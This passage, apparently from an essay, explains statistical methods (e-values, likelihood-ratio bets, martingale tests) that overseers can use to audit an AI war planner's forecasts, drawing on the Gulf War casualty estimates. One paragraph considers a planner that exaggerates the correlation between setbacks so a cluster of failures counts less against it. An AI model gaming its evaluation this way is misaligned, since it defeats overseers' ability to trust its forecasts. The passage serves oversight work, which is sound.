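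If the overseers accept a 5% chance of wrongly condemning the planner and a 20% chance of wrongly clearing it, Wald's approximate boundaries are (1 − 0.20)/0.05 = 16 and 0.20/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.21. Six forecasts in a row without a setback would bring the accumulated likelihood ratio to 0.18, below the lower boundary, and the overseers would clear the planner early in phase two.

That makes sense for a factory deciding whether to accept a batch of shells, but not for a war, where conditions change and the overseers have no reason to stop watching. The evidence total with a threshold of 20 has only the upper boundary, like the later "tests of power one" of Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins, which never accept the hypothesis and continue until they reject it.

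A long quiet spell can still hide a later decline. If phases one and two passed without any setbacks, the total would be 0.1, and it would have to rise two-hundredfold to reach 20. To guard against this, the overseers could divide the sceptic's starting capital into five equal parts and start betting with one part in each phase. The sum of the parts still averages 1 if the planner is right, so the 5% limit holds, but each part starts at 0.2 and would have to grow a hundredfold to reach 20 by itself.

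### What the 21.6 is evidence against

The hypothesis that the planner's probabilities are right is demanding, and a planner can fail it while still forecasting better than its rival. If the true chance of every setback were 25%, the planner's 20% would be too low but much closer than the rival's 40%.

Henzi and Ziegel derive a separate e-value for the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as accurate as another by expected Brier score. When the planner gives 20% and the rival 40%, the planner has the better expected score whenever the true risk is below 30%, the midpoint. The test must therefore allow for a true risk of up to 30%, so 30% replaces the planner's 20% in the ratio. A setback now contributes a factor of 0.40/0.30 = 4/3, and its absence a factor of 0.60/0.70 = 6/7.

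| Hypothesis under test | Factor for a setback | Factor for no setback | Total after nine setbacks in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's probabilities are right | 2 | 0.75 | 21.6 |
| The planner is at least as accurate as the rival by Brier score | 4/3 | 6/7 | 2.4 |

The same record is strong evidence against the planner's probabilities but hardly any evidence that the rival is more accurate. The likelihood ratio for the second hypothesis would have reached 20 only if fourteen of the twenty setbacks had happened. The overseers should stop taking the planner's 20% at face value, but they have little reason yet to replace it with the rival's forecasts. If they were sure that one of the two forecasters was exactly right, they could choose between them by combining the ratio of 21.6 with their prior odds.

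The ratio of 21.6 also counts against the slightly broader claim that each setback had a chance of 20% or less. If the true risk is *q*, the average factor is 2*q* + 0.75(1 − *q*) = 0.75 + 1.25*q*, which is at most 1 whenever *q* is at most 0.2. So as long as the rival is more pessimistic than the planner, the test penalizes only excessive optimism, and a planner that exaggerates the risks is no more likely to fail than one that gets them right.

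The test can miss mild optimism. If the true risk is 25%, the planner is too optimistic, but the evidence total tends to shrink because the sceptic is betting on 40%. A sceptic who doesn't trust any one alternative can spread the initial capital over several, which Ramdas and colleagues call the method of mixtures. Suppose the overseers divide it equally among sceptics who bet on risks of 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. After nine setbacks in twenty, the four have 8.8, 21.6, 21.7 and 9.6 times their stakes, and the average is 15.4. Hedging would have kept the total below 20 here, but it gives some protection if the rival's numbers are badly wrong. The overseers must fix the alternatives and their shares before phase one.

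### Better every time or better on average

Henzi and Ziegel's accuracy hypothesis also requires the planner to be at least as accurate as the rival on every forecast, given what was known at the time. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* criticises this requirement because few people would believe it of two unrelated forecasters. Its example is a forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on the other six days. A powerful enough test will reject the claim that the other forecaster is always at least as good, which could mislead anyone who takes the rejection to show who is better overall. In the valley, the rival might likewise be better only at forecasting whether trucks can use the supply road.

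Henzi and Ziegel's rain data include a similar case. For one-day forecasts at Brussels airport, two versions of a statistical model had mean Brier scores of 0.117 and 0.118. An ordinary test of the average difference was inconclusive, with a p-value of 0.07, but the e-value against the weaker version was about 130. Henzi and Ziegel attribute the differing results to the tests' different hypotheses, since even tiny advantages eventually accumulate into strong evidence that one forecaster isn't always at least as good as the other.

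*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* instead estimates the average difference in scores, with a margin of error that remains valid however often anyone checks it. The method doesn't assume that the risks stay constant or that the events are independent, so it suits a war. But it needs a lot of data. In the campaign, the planner's mean Brier score was 0.31 and the rival's was 0.25. The simplest of the published formulas gives this difference of 0.06 a margin of error of about 0.14 at the 95% level, so the planner could easily be the better forecaster on average. In a comparison of the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games, the method needed about 10,000 games to establish that the odds were better.

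### How many forecasts it takes

The speed of detection depends mainly on how much the forecasters disagree. If the rival's 40% is right and the planner says 20%, the logarithm of the evidence total grows on average by

0.4 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 0.75 = 0.105

per forecast. Reaching 20 requires ln 20 = 3.0, which takes about 29 forecasts at that rate, and the campaign has only twenty. With the planner at 10% the growth is 0.311, and about 10 forecasts are enough.

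| Planner | Rival, assumed right | Forecasts needed to reach 20 | Chance that twenty forecasts end at 20 or more | Forecasts needed to reach 20 on the Brier hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 106 | 2% | 468 |
| 20% | 40% | 29 | 40% | 133 |
| 10% | 40% | 10 | 75% | 55 |
| 5% | 40% | 5 | 95% | 39 |

A different statistic would not avoid this. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that any test that keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α, and is certain to reject a false hypothesis eventually, needs on average at least ln(1/α) observations divided by the average growth of the logarithm per observation under the best possible bet. For the planner at 20% and a true risk of 40%, that is 28.6 forecasts. The proof assumes independent observations from a single unchanging distribution. A campaign will not satisfy this exactly,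 but the result is still a reason not to expect quick answers.

A total below 20 at the end of the campaign would not show that the planner's forecasts were sound. Even if every setback really had a 40% chance, the total would fail to reach 20 more often than not. The test is good at detecting a badly overconfident planner but poor at detecting one that is moderately wrong.

The overseers could ask eight questions per phase instead of four. That would give forty forecasts and raise the chance of ending at 20 or more from 40% to roughly 68%. But the additional questions would need the same drones and analysts, and they would be more likely to fail together. Choosing questions on which the forecasters are likely to disagree sharply would also help, and it would take fewer resources. The overseers have to do this before they see the forecasts, for instance by asking about the assumptions in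 the plan that the officers from the neighbouring division find hardest to believe.

### Auditing other opaque forecasters

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) applies the same mathematics to AI models already in use. Its monitor tracks where each outcome falls within the model's stated distribution. If a planner gave a 70% chance to 50 casualties or fewer, and there were exactly 50, the outcome falls at 0.70. The monitor bets that the pattern of these positions will change. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of 10,000 simulated data streams, within its guaranteed limit of 5%. Several common detectors without such a guarantee raised one in about 90% or more of the streams.

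Farran's monitor would not have flagged the planner in the campaign, because it detects changes in calibration. If a planner forecasts 20% when the true probability is 45%, from the first phase to the last, its calibration never changes. The monitor also needs far more data than a campaign provides. It took 77 observations on average to raise the alarm after a sudden change and 189 after a gradual one. When the change came in three sudden steps, each affecting a wider range of inputs, it took 1,919. ADWIN, a conventional detector, was faster in every scenario and had fewer false alarms in this particular test. The monitor might suit a planner that makes hundreds of small logistics forecasts a day.

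In *Bet on Features*, Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026) audit models that forecast quantiles, such as the sales figure that a shop should stay below on 70% of days. Their auditor bets against the model and rejects it once the auditor's capital has grown twentyfold. They tested Chronos-2, a popular forecasting model, on sales data from 1,115 shops. Auditors who checked only how often sales stayed below the forecast rarely rejected the model at the middle quantiles. Auditors who also knew which days had promotions, or which were Saturdays, rejected it far more often. An auditor who knows less than the forecaster will not raise more false alarms, but may miss errors that depend on information the auditor lacks.

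The same could happen in the valley. Suppose the planner says 20% for everything, and the true risk is 35% for the ten questions that depend on the river and 5% for the other ten, so the planner is right on average. A rival that says 40% throughout would typically end the campaign with an accumulated likelihood ratio of about 0.16, which would seem to favor the planner. A rival that knew which questions depended on the river, and said 35% and 5%, would typically end at about 4.7. After only twenty forecasts, that is not enough to reject the planner, but it does correctly favor the second rival. This is another reason to give the rival the same intelligence reports as the planner.

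Overseers can also use quantile bets to check the planner's casualty distributions. If its 90th percentile is right, casualties should exceed that figure in only 10% of phases. A sceptic who thinks the figure is too low might bet as if the chance were 40%, which multiplies the capital by 4 each time casualties exceed the figure and by two thirds each time they don't. If casualties exceeded it in three of the five phases, the sceptic would have 4³ × (2/3)², or about 28, times the original stake, and the overseers would have strong evidence that the planner's upper estimates were too low.

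## Forecasts that fail together

The evidence total of 21.6 is calculated as if the four forecasts in each phase were separate pieces of evidence, but in battle they rarely are. Suppose the staff overlook an enemy battalion hidden near the bridge. Its attack can take the bridge, push casualties over the threshold and open the way for the enemy's reserve brigade, all within a day. A storm can close the supply road and ground the drones, leaving the guard at the bridge without accurate artillery support. In either case the record shows several setbacks, although the planner made only one mistake or had one piece of bad luck.

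In the extreme version, all four setbacks in a phase happen together or not at all. Suppose the planner's 20% for each is correct and the rival says 40%. A bad phase then multiplies the evidence total by 2⁴ = 16, and a quiet one by 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. The average factor is

0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 3.45,

although a fair bet against a correct planner should average at most 1. Over five phases, a sceptic who knows nothing that the planner doesn't would on average turn 1 into about 490.

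A single bad phase takes the total only to 16. Two bad phases and two quiet ones give 16² × 0.75⁸ = 25.6, but with a third quiet phase the total is only 8.1. So the total reaches 20 if at least two of the first four phases are bad, which has a probability of

1 − 0.8⁴ − 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³ = 18%.

Ville's inequality applies only to fair bets, and these bets weren't fair, so it didn't limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% as the overseers thought. Multiplying the ratios implies that the planner gave four simultaneous setbacks a probability of 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. The planner made no such forecast, and the true probability is 1 in 5.

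### Joint forecasts

The most informative remedy is to ask both forecasters for a probability for each of the 16 possible combinations of results in a phase (a joint distribution). The overseers then divide the probability the rival gave to the combination that occurred by the probability the planner gave it. In the extreme version, this gives 40/20 = 2 for a bad phase and 60/80 = 0.75 for a quiet one, so four linked setbacks count as one.

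Describing a common cause is easier than stating and explaining sixteen probabilities. Suppose the planner assigns a 10% chance to a bad week, from something like a storm or a hidden battalion. Each setback has a 65% chance in a bad week and a 15% chance otherwise. Each setback still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of all four rises from 0.16% to 1.8%. The rival assigns a 30% chance to a bad week, with each setback at 75% in a bad week and 25% otherwise, so each has a 40% chance overall and all four together have a 9.8% chance.

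| Setbacks in the phase | Ratios multiplied | Joint forecasts | Ratios averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.78 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 3.27 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 16.00 | 5.33 | 2.00 |
| **Total for the campaign** | **21.6** | **9.0** | **3.8** |

The last row uses the campaign's actual record of one setback in phase one and two in each later phase. With these joint forecasts, the evidence against the planner is less than half as strong as it seemed.

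A planner might exaggerate the links between setbacks so that a cluster of them is only weak evidence against its forecasts. That would be risky, because a forecast that setbacks come all together or not at all leaves almost no probability for phases with one or two setbacks, and all five phases had one or two.

The planner could also issue each forecast after the previous event has settled. In the same example, one setback makes a bad week more likely, so the planner raises its probability for the next setback from 20% to 31%, and the rival raises its own from 40% to 53%. If all four setbacks happen, the ratios of the rival's probabilities to the planner's are 2, 1.7, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to the same 5.3. However, three of the four phase-one questions run until noon on day six, so the overseers would have to stagger the deadlines, and the later forecasts might extend only a day ahead.

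### Averaging, and what it costs

If the forecasters gave only separate probabilities, the overseers can average the four ratios within each phase and multiply those averages across phases. If the planner is right, each ratio is an e-value, meaning that its expected value is at most 1. The same is true of the mean of the four, however strongly the setbacks are linked. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, prove that when any other rule that treats all e-values alike and works under every kind of dependence gives a result above 1, the mean is at least as large.

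The test is slow with averaging. Five bad phases out of five give a total of only 2⁵ = 32, and four bad phases with one quiet one give 2⁴ × 0.75 = 12. If setbacks come all together or not at all, averaging loses no evidence, because joint forecasts would give the same factors of 2 and 0.75. When setbacks are less closely linked, averaging discards evidence, as the table shows.

The overseers could instead keep one running total for each type of question and average the four totals. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) shows that such an average stays valid even when the totals depend on each other. This works better if the planner is bad at one type of question. If five of the nine setbacks were in the ground questions, two in enemy reactions and one in each of the others, the average would be 8.7, compared with 2.4 if the setbacks were spread as evenly as possible. As with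 the scoring rule, the overseers must choose the method before phase one.

They may also give some questions more weight. Cosmologists have a similar problem, because each data release from the DESI sky survey reuses earlier observations. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) notes that unequal weights are valid if the analysts fix them in advance.

### How few separate chances a campaign offers

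A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much linked results are worth. If *n* results have an average correlation of ρ with each other, their mean is about as informative as the mean of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent results. In the bad-week example, the planner's probabilities imply a correlation of 0.14 between setbacks in the same phase, so the campaign's twenty questions are worth about 14. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth eight, and in the extreme version five. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a more severe case. When a small language model made repeated rough estimates of the same quantities, its errors had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.1 independent ones.

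Forecasting contests have the same weakness. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that the 2024 American presidential election affected many questions about 2025. A forecaster who assumed the right winner would have done very well on all of them, so a good record may rest on a few lucky guesses. They suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, acknowledges that its significance tests treat questions as independent and may therefore overstate confidence. It cites the variety of its questions as some reassurance, but the overseers lack that variety because all their questions concern one brigade in one valley.

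A rival can be lucky in the same way. If it happened to guess that the enemy had a hidden battalion, it could beat the planner on three questions at once, and the overseers might mistake one good guess for general skill.

A cause can also last for several phases, as with rocket artillery that the enemy secretly moved into the valley. Multiplying from phase to phase is still valid. The planner may have had no evidence of the rockets in phase one. But if it still forecasts 20% after two phases with far more setbacks than it forecast, it hasn't updated on them, and the total should penalize that.

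### Overlapping deadlines

Some phase-one answers become final only after phase two has begun, so the planner makes its phase-two forecasts without them. The provisional answers mostly solve this if they rarely change.

Daily forecasts overlap far more. Suppose that every evening the planner gives the probability that the supply road will be closed at noon three days later. On Thursday morning a flood closes the road until Sunday. The forecasts from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday all miss the closure, and the planner could not correct the later two because it made them before the flood. If each miss has a ratio of 2, multiplying the ratios gives a factor of 8 for a single flood.

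Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, give a correction. The overseers divide the daily forecasts into three series. One contains the forecasts from Monday, Thursday, Sunday and so on, and the other two start on Tuesday and Wednesday. Within a series, the planner always knows the previous answer before it makes the next forecast, so the overseers can multiply the ratios. They then average the three products. In general, if each forecast settles *h* steps after the planner makes it, there are *h* series with products *M*₁ to *M*ₕ, and the combined evidence is

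(*M*₁ + *M*₂ + … + *M*ₕ) / *h*.

The flood doubles each of the three products, so their average also doubles, which is the right increase for a single event. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) uses the same grouping to test AI models of biological systems.

This average is valid on a date that the overseers fix in advance, but they can't stop just because it reaches 20. Suppose it stands at 21 on a Wednesday evening, with two earlier forecasts still unresolved, and engineers report that the road will certainly stay open until the weekend. Those two forecasts are about to lower the average, so overseers who stopped at once would be stopping while it was misleadingly high.

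The overseers can wait for the open forecasts to resolve and include them, or they can raise the threshold. Arnold and colleagues show that the overseers can average the highest value each series has reached so far if they multiply the threshold by e × ln *h*. With three series (*h* = 3), the threshold rises from 20 to about 60.

The overseers could also assume the worst about the open forecasts, as Henzi and Ziegel did. When the planner gives 20% and the rival 40%, each open forecast belongs to a different series and can shrink it by at most a quarter, so a threshold of 20/0.75, or about 27, is enough. But if the planner gave 1% and the rival 99% on one open forecast, the threshold would be nearly 2,000.

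If the overseers had no provisional answers and had to apply the correction to whole phases, they would keep one total for phases one, three and five and another for phases two and four. These totals would end at 4.3 and 5.1, averaging 4.7 instead of 21.6, even before the overseers allowed for shared causes within a phase.

### The correction in practice

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (August 2026) tried the method on economic data in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*. They tested several models that forecast monthly inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, using 470 months of results for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area. Like Farran's monitor, their tests tracked where each outcome fell within the forecast distribution, and bets against a model gained value when these positions were unevenly spread.

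Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast several economic series together, gave ranges that were too narrow, and most of the evidence against them came in short episodes. In the United States, the evidence jumped during the financial crisis of 2008–09, to between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁶ depending on the version and horizon. In the euro area, it jumped during the inflation surge of 2021–22. The evidence against one version's three-month forecasts had crossed the corrected threshold by mid-2021.

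A conventional test of the whole period often missed such episodes. For example, it showed no significant problem (p = 0.815) with the one-month euro-area forecasts of a dynamic factor model, which summarises many economic series in a few common trends. But the evidence total for the same forecasts, after staying near 1 for most of the period, began rising in late 2022 and reached about ten million. One-month forecasts don't overlap, so this total needed no correction for overlap.

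The method was weaker at longer horizons. For the same model's six-month American forecasts, the 2008–09 crisis raised the total only moderately, and strong evidence came only in 2021. In the early 2000s, the total for the one-month American forecasts fell when the model's ranges went from too wide to too narrow, because the bets still assumed they were too wide. The overseers should therefore not take a falling total as proof that the planner has improved.

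Grob and colleagues ran the models on historical data, so their results show what a monitor would have detected, but nobody had to act on it. They also had far more evidence than a campaign offers. At a 12-month horizon, the correction multiplies the threshold by 6.8, which makes little difference to a total of 10³⁶. The campaign's total ended at only 21.6, even without any correction.

### Repeated forecasts of one event

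Suppose the overseers also ask, before each phase, for the probability of final victory, meaning that the brigade will have closed the pass by day thirty. The campaign has only one ending, so they can't score these five forecasts as five separate successes or failures, but they can examine the revisions. The average of the planner's possible next forecasts must equal its current one. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. If the planner's forecast is 80% now but the average of its possible forecasts for next week is 70%, it should forecast 70% now.

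A steady trend in the forecasts does not by itself break the rule. Suppose victory fails only if enemy reinforcements arrive, with a 10% chance in each of five phases. A perfect forecaster starts at 0.9⁵ = 59%, then gives 66%, 73%, 81% and 90% as long as none arrive. Each rise is balanced by the 10% chance that the forecast would have fallen to zero.

Other trends do reveal a fault. Suppose bad news cuts the true chance of victory from 80% to 40%, but the planner moves its forecast only halfway to the true chance at each update. Without further news, its forecasts will be 60%, then 50%, then 45%. Anyone who knows this pattern can predict the next revision.

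Wilkinson and Ferro published a test for such faults in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (June 2026). It uses each new forecast to produce a stand-in outcome for the previous one. If the planner forecasts 80% and then 60%, a computer draws a stand-in outcome with a 60% chance of victory and scores the 80% forecast against it. The computer does the same for every later pair of consecutive forecasts, and scores only the last forecast against the real outcome. If the planner revises its forecasts properly, its 80% forecasts will get a stand-in victory 80% of the time, whatever it forecast earlier. The reluctant planner fails the test because, after it drops from 80% to 60%, its next forecast averages 50%, so the 60% forecast gets a stand-in victory only half the time.

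The test also works for quantities. Suppose the planner first spreads its forecast of total casualties evenly between 200 and 600, then narrows it to between 300 and 500. A random draw from the second forecast might be 450, which is 62.5% of the way through the first. Over many revisions, these positions should spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If they bunch in the middle, the early forecasts were too wide. Checking only the average revision would miss this, because the centre of the forecasts may still be shifting as it should.

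Wilkinson and Ferro stress that their test mainly checks whether a forecaster is consistent. A planner that forecasts 70% before every phase will pass at every step except possibly the last, even if its real chance of victory is 5%. They also construct a faulty series that passes when they compare neighbouring forecasts but fails when they compare the first with the third. A single campaign gives only four revisions, far too few for a useful test. The overseers could collect hundreds by running the planner through wargames beforehand, but these would help only if the planner revises its forecasts in a similar way during war.

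A second check catches a planner that overreacts. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) gives the rule that beliefs should on average move only as much as uncertainty falls. For a probability *p*, uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), and movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. A planner that starts at 80% has an uncertainty of 0.16, so its squared changes up to the final outcome should add up to 0.16 on average. If it forecasts 80%, 40%, 80% and 30%, and the brigade then wins (100%), they add up to 1.06. Dividing 1.06 by 0.16 gives 6.6, which is an e-value against the planner's forecasts because the ratio averages 1 for a planner that updates correctly.

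Language models have failed tests of this kind. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's starting belief predicted how that belief would change as it reasoned step by step. In 51 of 54 setups, models that leaned one way tended to move further that way. The effect was small on forecasting questions, where a model that started at 80% gained about one percentage point more per step than one that started at 50%. Larger effects were associated with worse Brier scores. The study is only a weak guide to how a current planner would revise its forecasts during a campaign, because its models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which are now old, and it examined how models reasoned rather than how they responded to new evidence.

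The overseers also need to allow for random variation in the planner's answers. If its answer to the same question varies by chance between 75% and 85%, an unusually high answer will tend to precede a lower one, and its forecasts will seem to drift predictably even though its underlying estimate hasn't changed. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for similar noise when it tests the beliefs of AI agents. In the valley, the overseers could ask the planner the same question ten times before each phase and seal the average.

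## From a discredited forecaster to a decision about the plan

By day thirty the evidence total against the planner is 21.6, so the overseers have good reason to stop believing that each setback had a 20% chance. But the commander has to decide what to do with the brigade, and a plan can work even if the planner was badly wrong about the setbacks along the way. The American-led war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 shows how little wrong forecasts can reveal about whether a plan will fail.

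### The Gulf War forecasts

According to The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts*, medical staff at Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the Gulf War, reportedly told the defense secretary in December 1990 to expect 20,000 American casualties, including 7,000 killed. As late as mid-February, the Army's personnel command forecast 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat. The Congressional Research Service's *American War and Military Operations Casualties* (2020) puts the actual American toll at 148 battle deaths and 467 wounded, plus 235 deaths from other causes.

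Several analysts outside the government also made public forecasts before the ground war:

| Forecaster | US casualties | Killed | Length of ground war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command medical staff | 20,000 | 7,000 | Not given |
| Barry Posen, political scientist | 4,000 to 10,000 | 1,000 at the low end | About 20 days |
| Joshua Epstein, military analyst | 3,000 to 16,000 | 1,049 to 4,136 | 15 to 21 days |
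| Trevor Dupuy, retired colonel and historian | 5,759 | 1,154 | 10 to 14 days |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | Not given | Fewer than 1,000 | A week or less |
| **Actual result** | **615** | **148** | **About four days** |

Posen started from the loss rates of the Allies in Normandy in 1944 and the Israelis in 1967 and 1973. Epstein and Dupuy used mathematical models of combat. Mearsheimer judged, without a model, that the Iraqi army was much worse than its opponents. His forecast of "fewer than 1,000" deaths was the only one in the table that came true, although it would also have come true if 900 people had died instead of 148.

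Dupuy's row shows why forecasters should seal a single set of numbers. The 5,759 is his forecast for the scenario he preferred, but he had also published others. *The Military Option* (Aspin, 1991), a white paper by the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, gives Dupuy's estimate for an attack around the Iraqi defences as 9,000 casualties. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020), an Army monograph, attributes a forecast of 3,337 to him.

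None of these people gave probabilities, so nobody can score them properly. But suppose an AI planner had shared the common view and given a 95% chance of more than 3,000 American casualties, while a rival gave 40%. The actual number was lower, an outcome to which the planner had given 5% and the rival 60%, so the result would have counted against the planner by a factor of 60/5 = 12. A similar miss on a second question, such as whether the ground war would last ten days, would have taken the evidence total well past 20. Overseers with a simple rule to stop at 20 would then have halted a plan that was producing one of the most lopsided victories in modern military history.

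### What the forecasters got right

Almost all of them expected the campaign to succeed. Aspin described three possible outcomes, a "bloodless", a "rapid" and a "bloody" victory, and said that even the witnesses who feared much higher casualties did not doubt eventual success. *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997) points out that the surprise was how few soldiers the Coalition lost. Its loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the 1967 war, which some analysts had used as a model of a dramatic victory.

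Dupuy's casualty forecast was wrong by a factor of nine, but he also recommended a plan close to the one that worked. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* describes the plan as an air campaign, then raids along Iraq's borders while the bombing continued, and finally, if necessary, a ground attack to encircle the Iraqi army. The actual campaign bore "a striking resemblance" to this advice, according to the institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast*. The institute carries on Dupuy's work, so it is not a neutral judge, but the broad similarity is easy to see.

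Conversely, a planner whose forecasts pass every test may still propose a plan that will probably fail. For example, it may correctly give its own plan a 25% chance of success.

Some of the official forecasts may have been reasonable for a different plan. The Dupuy Institute thinks the earliest ones very likely assumed a frontal attack by a single Army corps and a Marine force. The government then chose a wide flanking attack with two Army corps, partly because it feared the casualties a frontal attack would bring. This can't excuse the December and February forecasts, which were made after the change.

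### Explanations after the war

In *Accuracy of Pre-Kuwait War Forecasts*, Dupuy (1991) reviewed his own forecasts less than three weeks after the fighting ended. He concluded that he had underestimated the effects of bombing and surprise, and the superiority of the American troops. With these inputs corrected, his model gave 496 casualties for the ground war. His breakdown of the actual losses adds up to 463, although he printed the total as 423.

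That close match is weak evidence for the model, because Dupuy already knew the outcome when he chose the new inputs. The Dupuy Institute notes that his review left out the details of the calculation, so nobody can check it. He deserves more credit for saying publicly, after the bombing started but before the ground attack, that his estimates were probably too high.

He also had bad data. He assumed that 480,000 Iraqi troops faced 435,000 Coalition troops. A later Air Force survey put the Iraqi force at 336,000 in January and at 200,000 to 220,000 by the time of the ground attack, against about 540,000 Coalition troops. In the valley, the sealed record of what the planner knew would help the overseers spot such errors.

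Epstein blamed the Iraqis for his forecast's failure. They "didn't resist", he told the Los Angeles Times (*Doomsday for War Forecasts*), and "If the war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." This might be a fair description of a conditional forecast, though it sounds like an excuse. Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, largely agrees about the facts, concluding that most Iraqi forces had little or no intention of fighting. Biddle, however, describes repeated American assaults on prepared Iraqi positions, including a battle in which 76 Iraqi T-72 tanks were wrecked and the Iraqis knocked out four American M1A1 tanks.

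If a forecast depends on the enemy resisting, the forecaster should define resistance and give it a probability in advance. Suppose the planner had given a 70% chance that the Iraqis would resist, with a 95% chance of more than 3,000 casualties if they did and 5% if they didn't. Its overall forecast would have been

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5% = 68%.

The low casualties would then have counted against it by a factor of 60/32, or about 1.9, instead of 12. This smaller penalty would apply only if the planner had seriously considered an Iraqi collapse beforehand, rather than thinking of it afterwards.

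### Counting only bad surprises

The overseers can avoid halting a campaign that is going better than forecast by keeping two evidence totals. One measures general accuracy and includes every likelihood ratio. The other, the adverse total, includes only bets that the planner is too optimistic.

Let *p* be the planner's probability of a setback and *r* the rival's. If *r* is higher than *p*, the adverse total uses the normal likelihood ratio. If *r* is equal to or lower than *p*, there is no bet and the factor is 1 whatever happens. When the true risk is *q*, the average factor for a bet is

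1 + (*q* − *p*)(*r* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Since *r* is higher than *p*, this is at most 1 whenever the true risk is no higher than the planner's forecast. The adverse test therefore penalises only excessive optimism, as the campaign's own total does. In the Gulf War example, the rival gave heavy casualties a lower probability than the planner did, so the adverse total would have stayed at 1 while the accuracy total rose to 12.

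The staff have to choose the bets from the sealed forecasts, before they know the results. Multiplying only the ratios for the setbacks that happened would be wrong. When the planner correctly gives a setback a 20% chance and the rival gives it 40%, that shortcut produces an average factor of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. After twenty such forecasts the average total would be about 38, even though every forecast by the planner was correct. In the invented campaign, counting only the nine setbacks would have given 2⁹ = 512 instead of 21.6.

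In that campaign the rival was more pessimistic on all twenty questions, so both totals are 21.6. With other rivals, the two totals could be very different.

A high accuracy total still matters when the adverse total is low, because excessive pessimism also does harm. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the campaign, said afterwards that his forces would not have stocked sixty days of supplies for such an easy fight. Anderson argues that the high estimates led the Army to favour medical support over combat power when it allocated transport and supplies. Mueller blames overestimates of the Iraqi army for unnecessary bombing and a delay to the ground attack. He also thinks they contributed to the war ending before the Coalition had damaged that army as much as it could. But he credits the overwhelming force that the overestimates led to with routing the Iraqis without killing many of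 them.

A high accuracy total should make the overseers revise numbers such as hospital beds and ammunition, and ask why things are going so well. An enemy who hardly resists may be beaten or may have withdrawn to a better position. Neither is a reason to stop automatically.

They also have to decide which outcomes count as bad. A quiet river in phase two would look like good news to an outsider, but it is a setback for the campaign because the planner had predicted that losing the bridge would lure the enemy across.

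### Plans whose evidence comes last

Even a perfect record of bad surprises is evidence about the final outcome only if the favourable and unfavourable accounts of the plan give different probabilities for the intermediate outcomes, and sometimes they don't. Suppose the planner predicts that the brigade will lose ground for four phases, draw the enemy's reserve deep into the valley and then close the pass behind it. A sceptical officer also expects the brigade to lose ground for four phases, but thinks it will then fail to close the pass. Both give each of the first sixteen setbacks a probability of 45%. Every likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so on day twenty-four the overseers know no more about which account is right than they did on day one.

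Small disagreements between the planner and the officer provide little evidence. If the planner says 45% and the officer correctly says 50%, the evidence total typically reaches only about 1.08 after sixteen forecasts, and reaching 20 would take roughly 600. The two don't disagree widely until phase five, when the planner might give the enemy a 20% chance of holding the pass and the officer 70%. If the enemy holds it, the ratio is 3.5, but by then the plan has already failed.

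The Gulf War had some of this structure. Aspin's scenarios for a "rapid" and a "bloody" victory both began with a long air campaign, in which he expected fairly light American losses. They differed on whether the bombing would destroy the Iraqi army's ability to fight. Low American casualties during the 38 days of bombing were consistent with both scenarios, so Washington could not have used them to predict what would happen when the ground attack began.

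Questions about the Iraqi army itself, such as how many of its soldiers had deserted, would have been better. Someone who expected a rapid victory should have given mass desertion a much higher probability than someone who expected a bloody one. The Air Force survey estimated that 25% to 30% of the Iraqi troops deserted during the bombing, but this would have been hard to establish at the time. Mueller says that Washington had banned reconnaissance flights over Iraq and Kuwait before the war, for fear of starting it too soon. More than a year after the fighting, the Pentagon was still reporting that there had been well over 500,000 Iraqi troops when it began.

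Before approving a plan, the overseers should therefore ask the planner and its critics for the first date on which their forecasts differ. If that date comes before the brigade crosses the river, scoring can inform the decision to cross. If it comes afterwards, the overseers can look for earlier signs of who is right or arrange a limited trial, such as giving up one small position to see whether the enemy follows. If neither is possible, they have to judge the plan on other grounds and should not take four phases of expected losses as confirmation of it.

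### From the evidence total to the chance of success

Suppose one of the two setbacks in phase five was the failure to close the pass, and the planner now proposes a sixth phase to try again. The overseers need the probability that this will work, which they cannot work out from the 21.6 alone.

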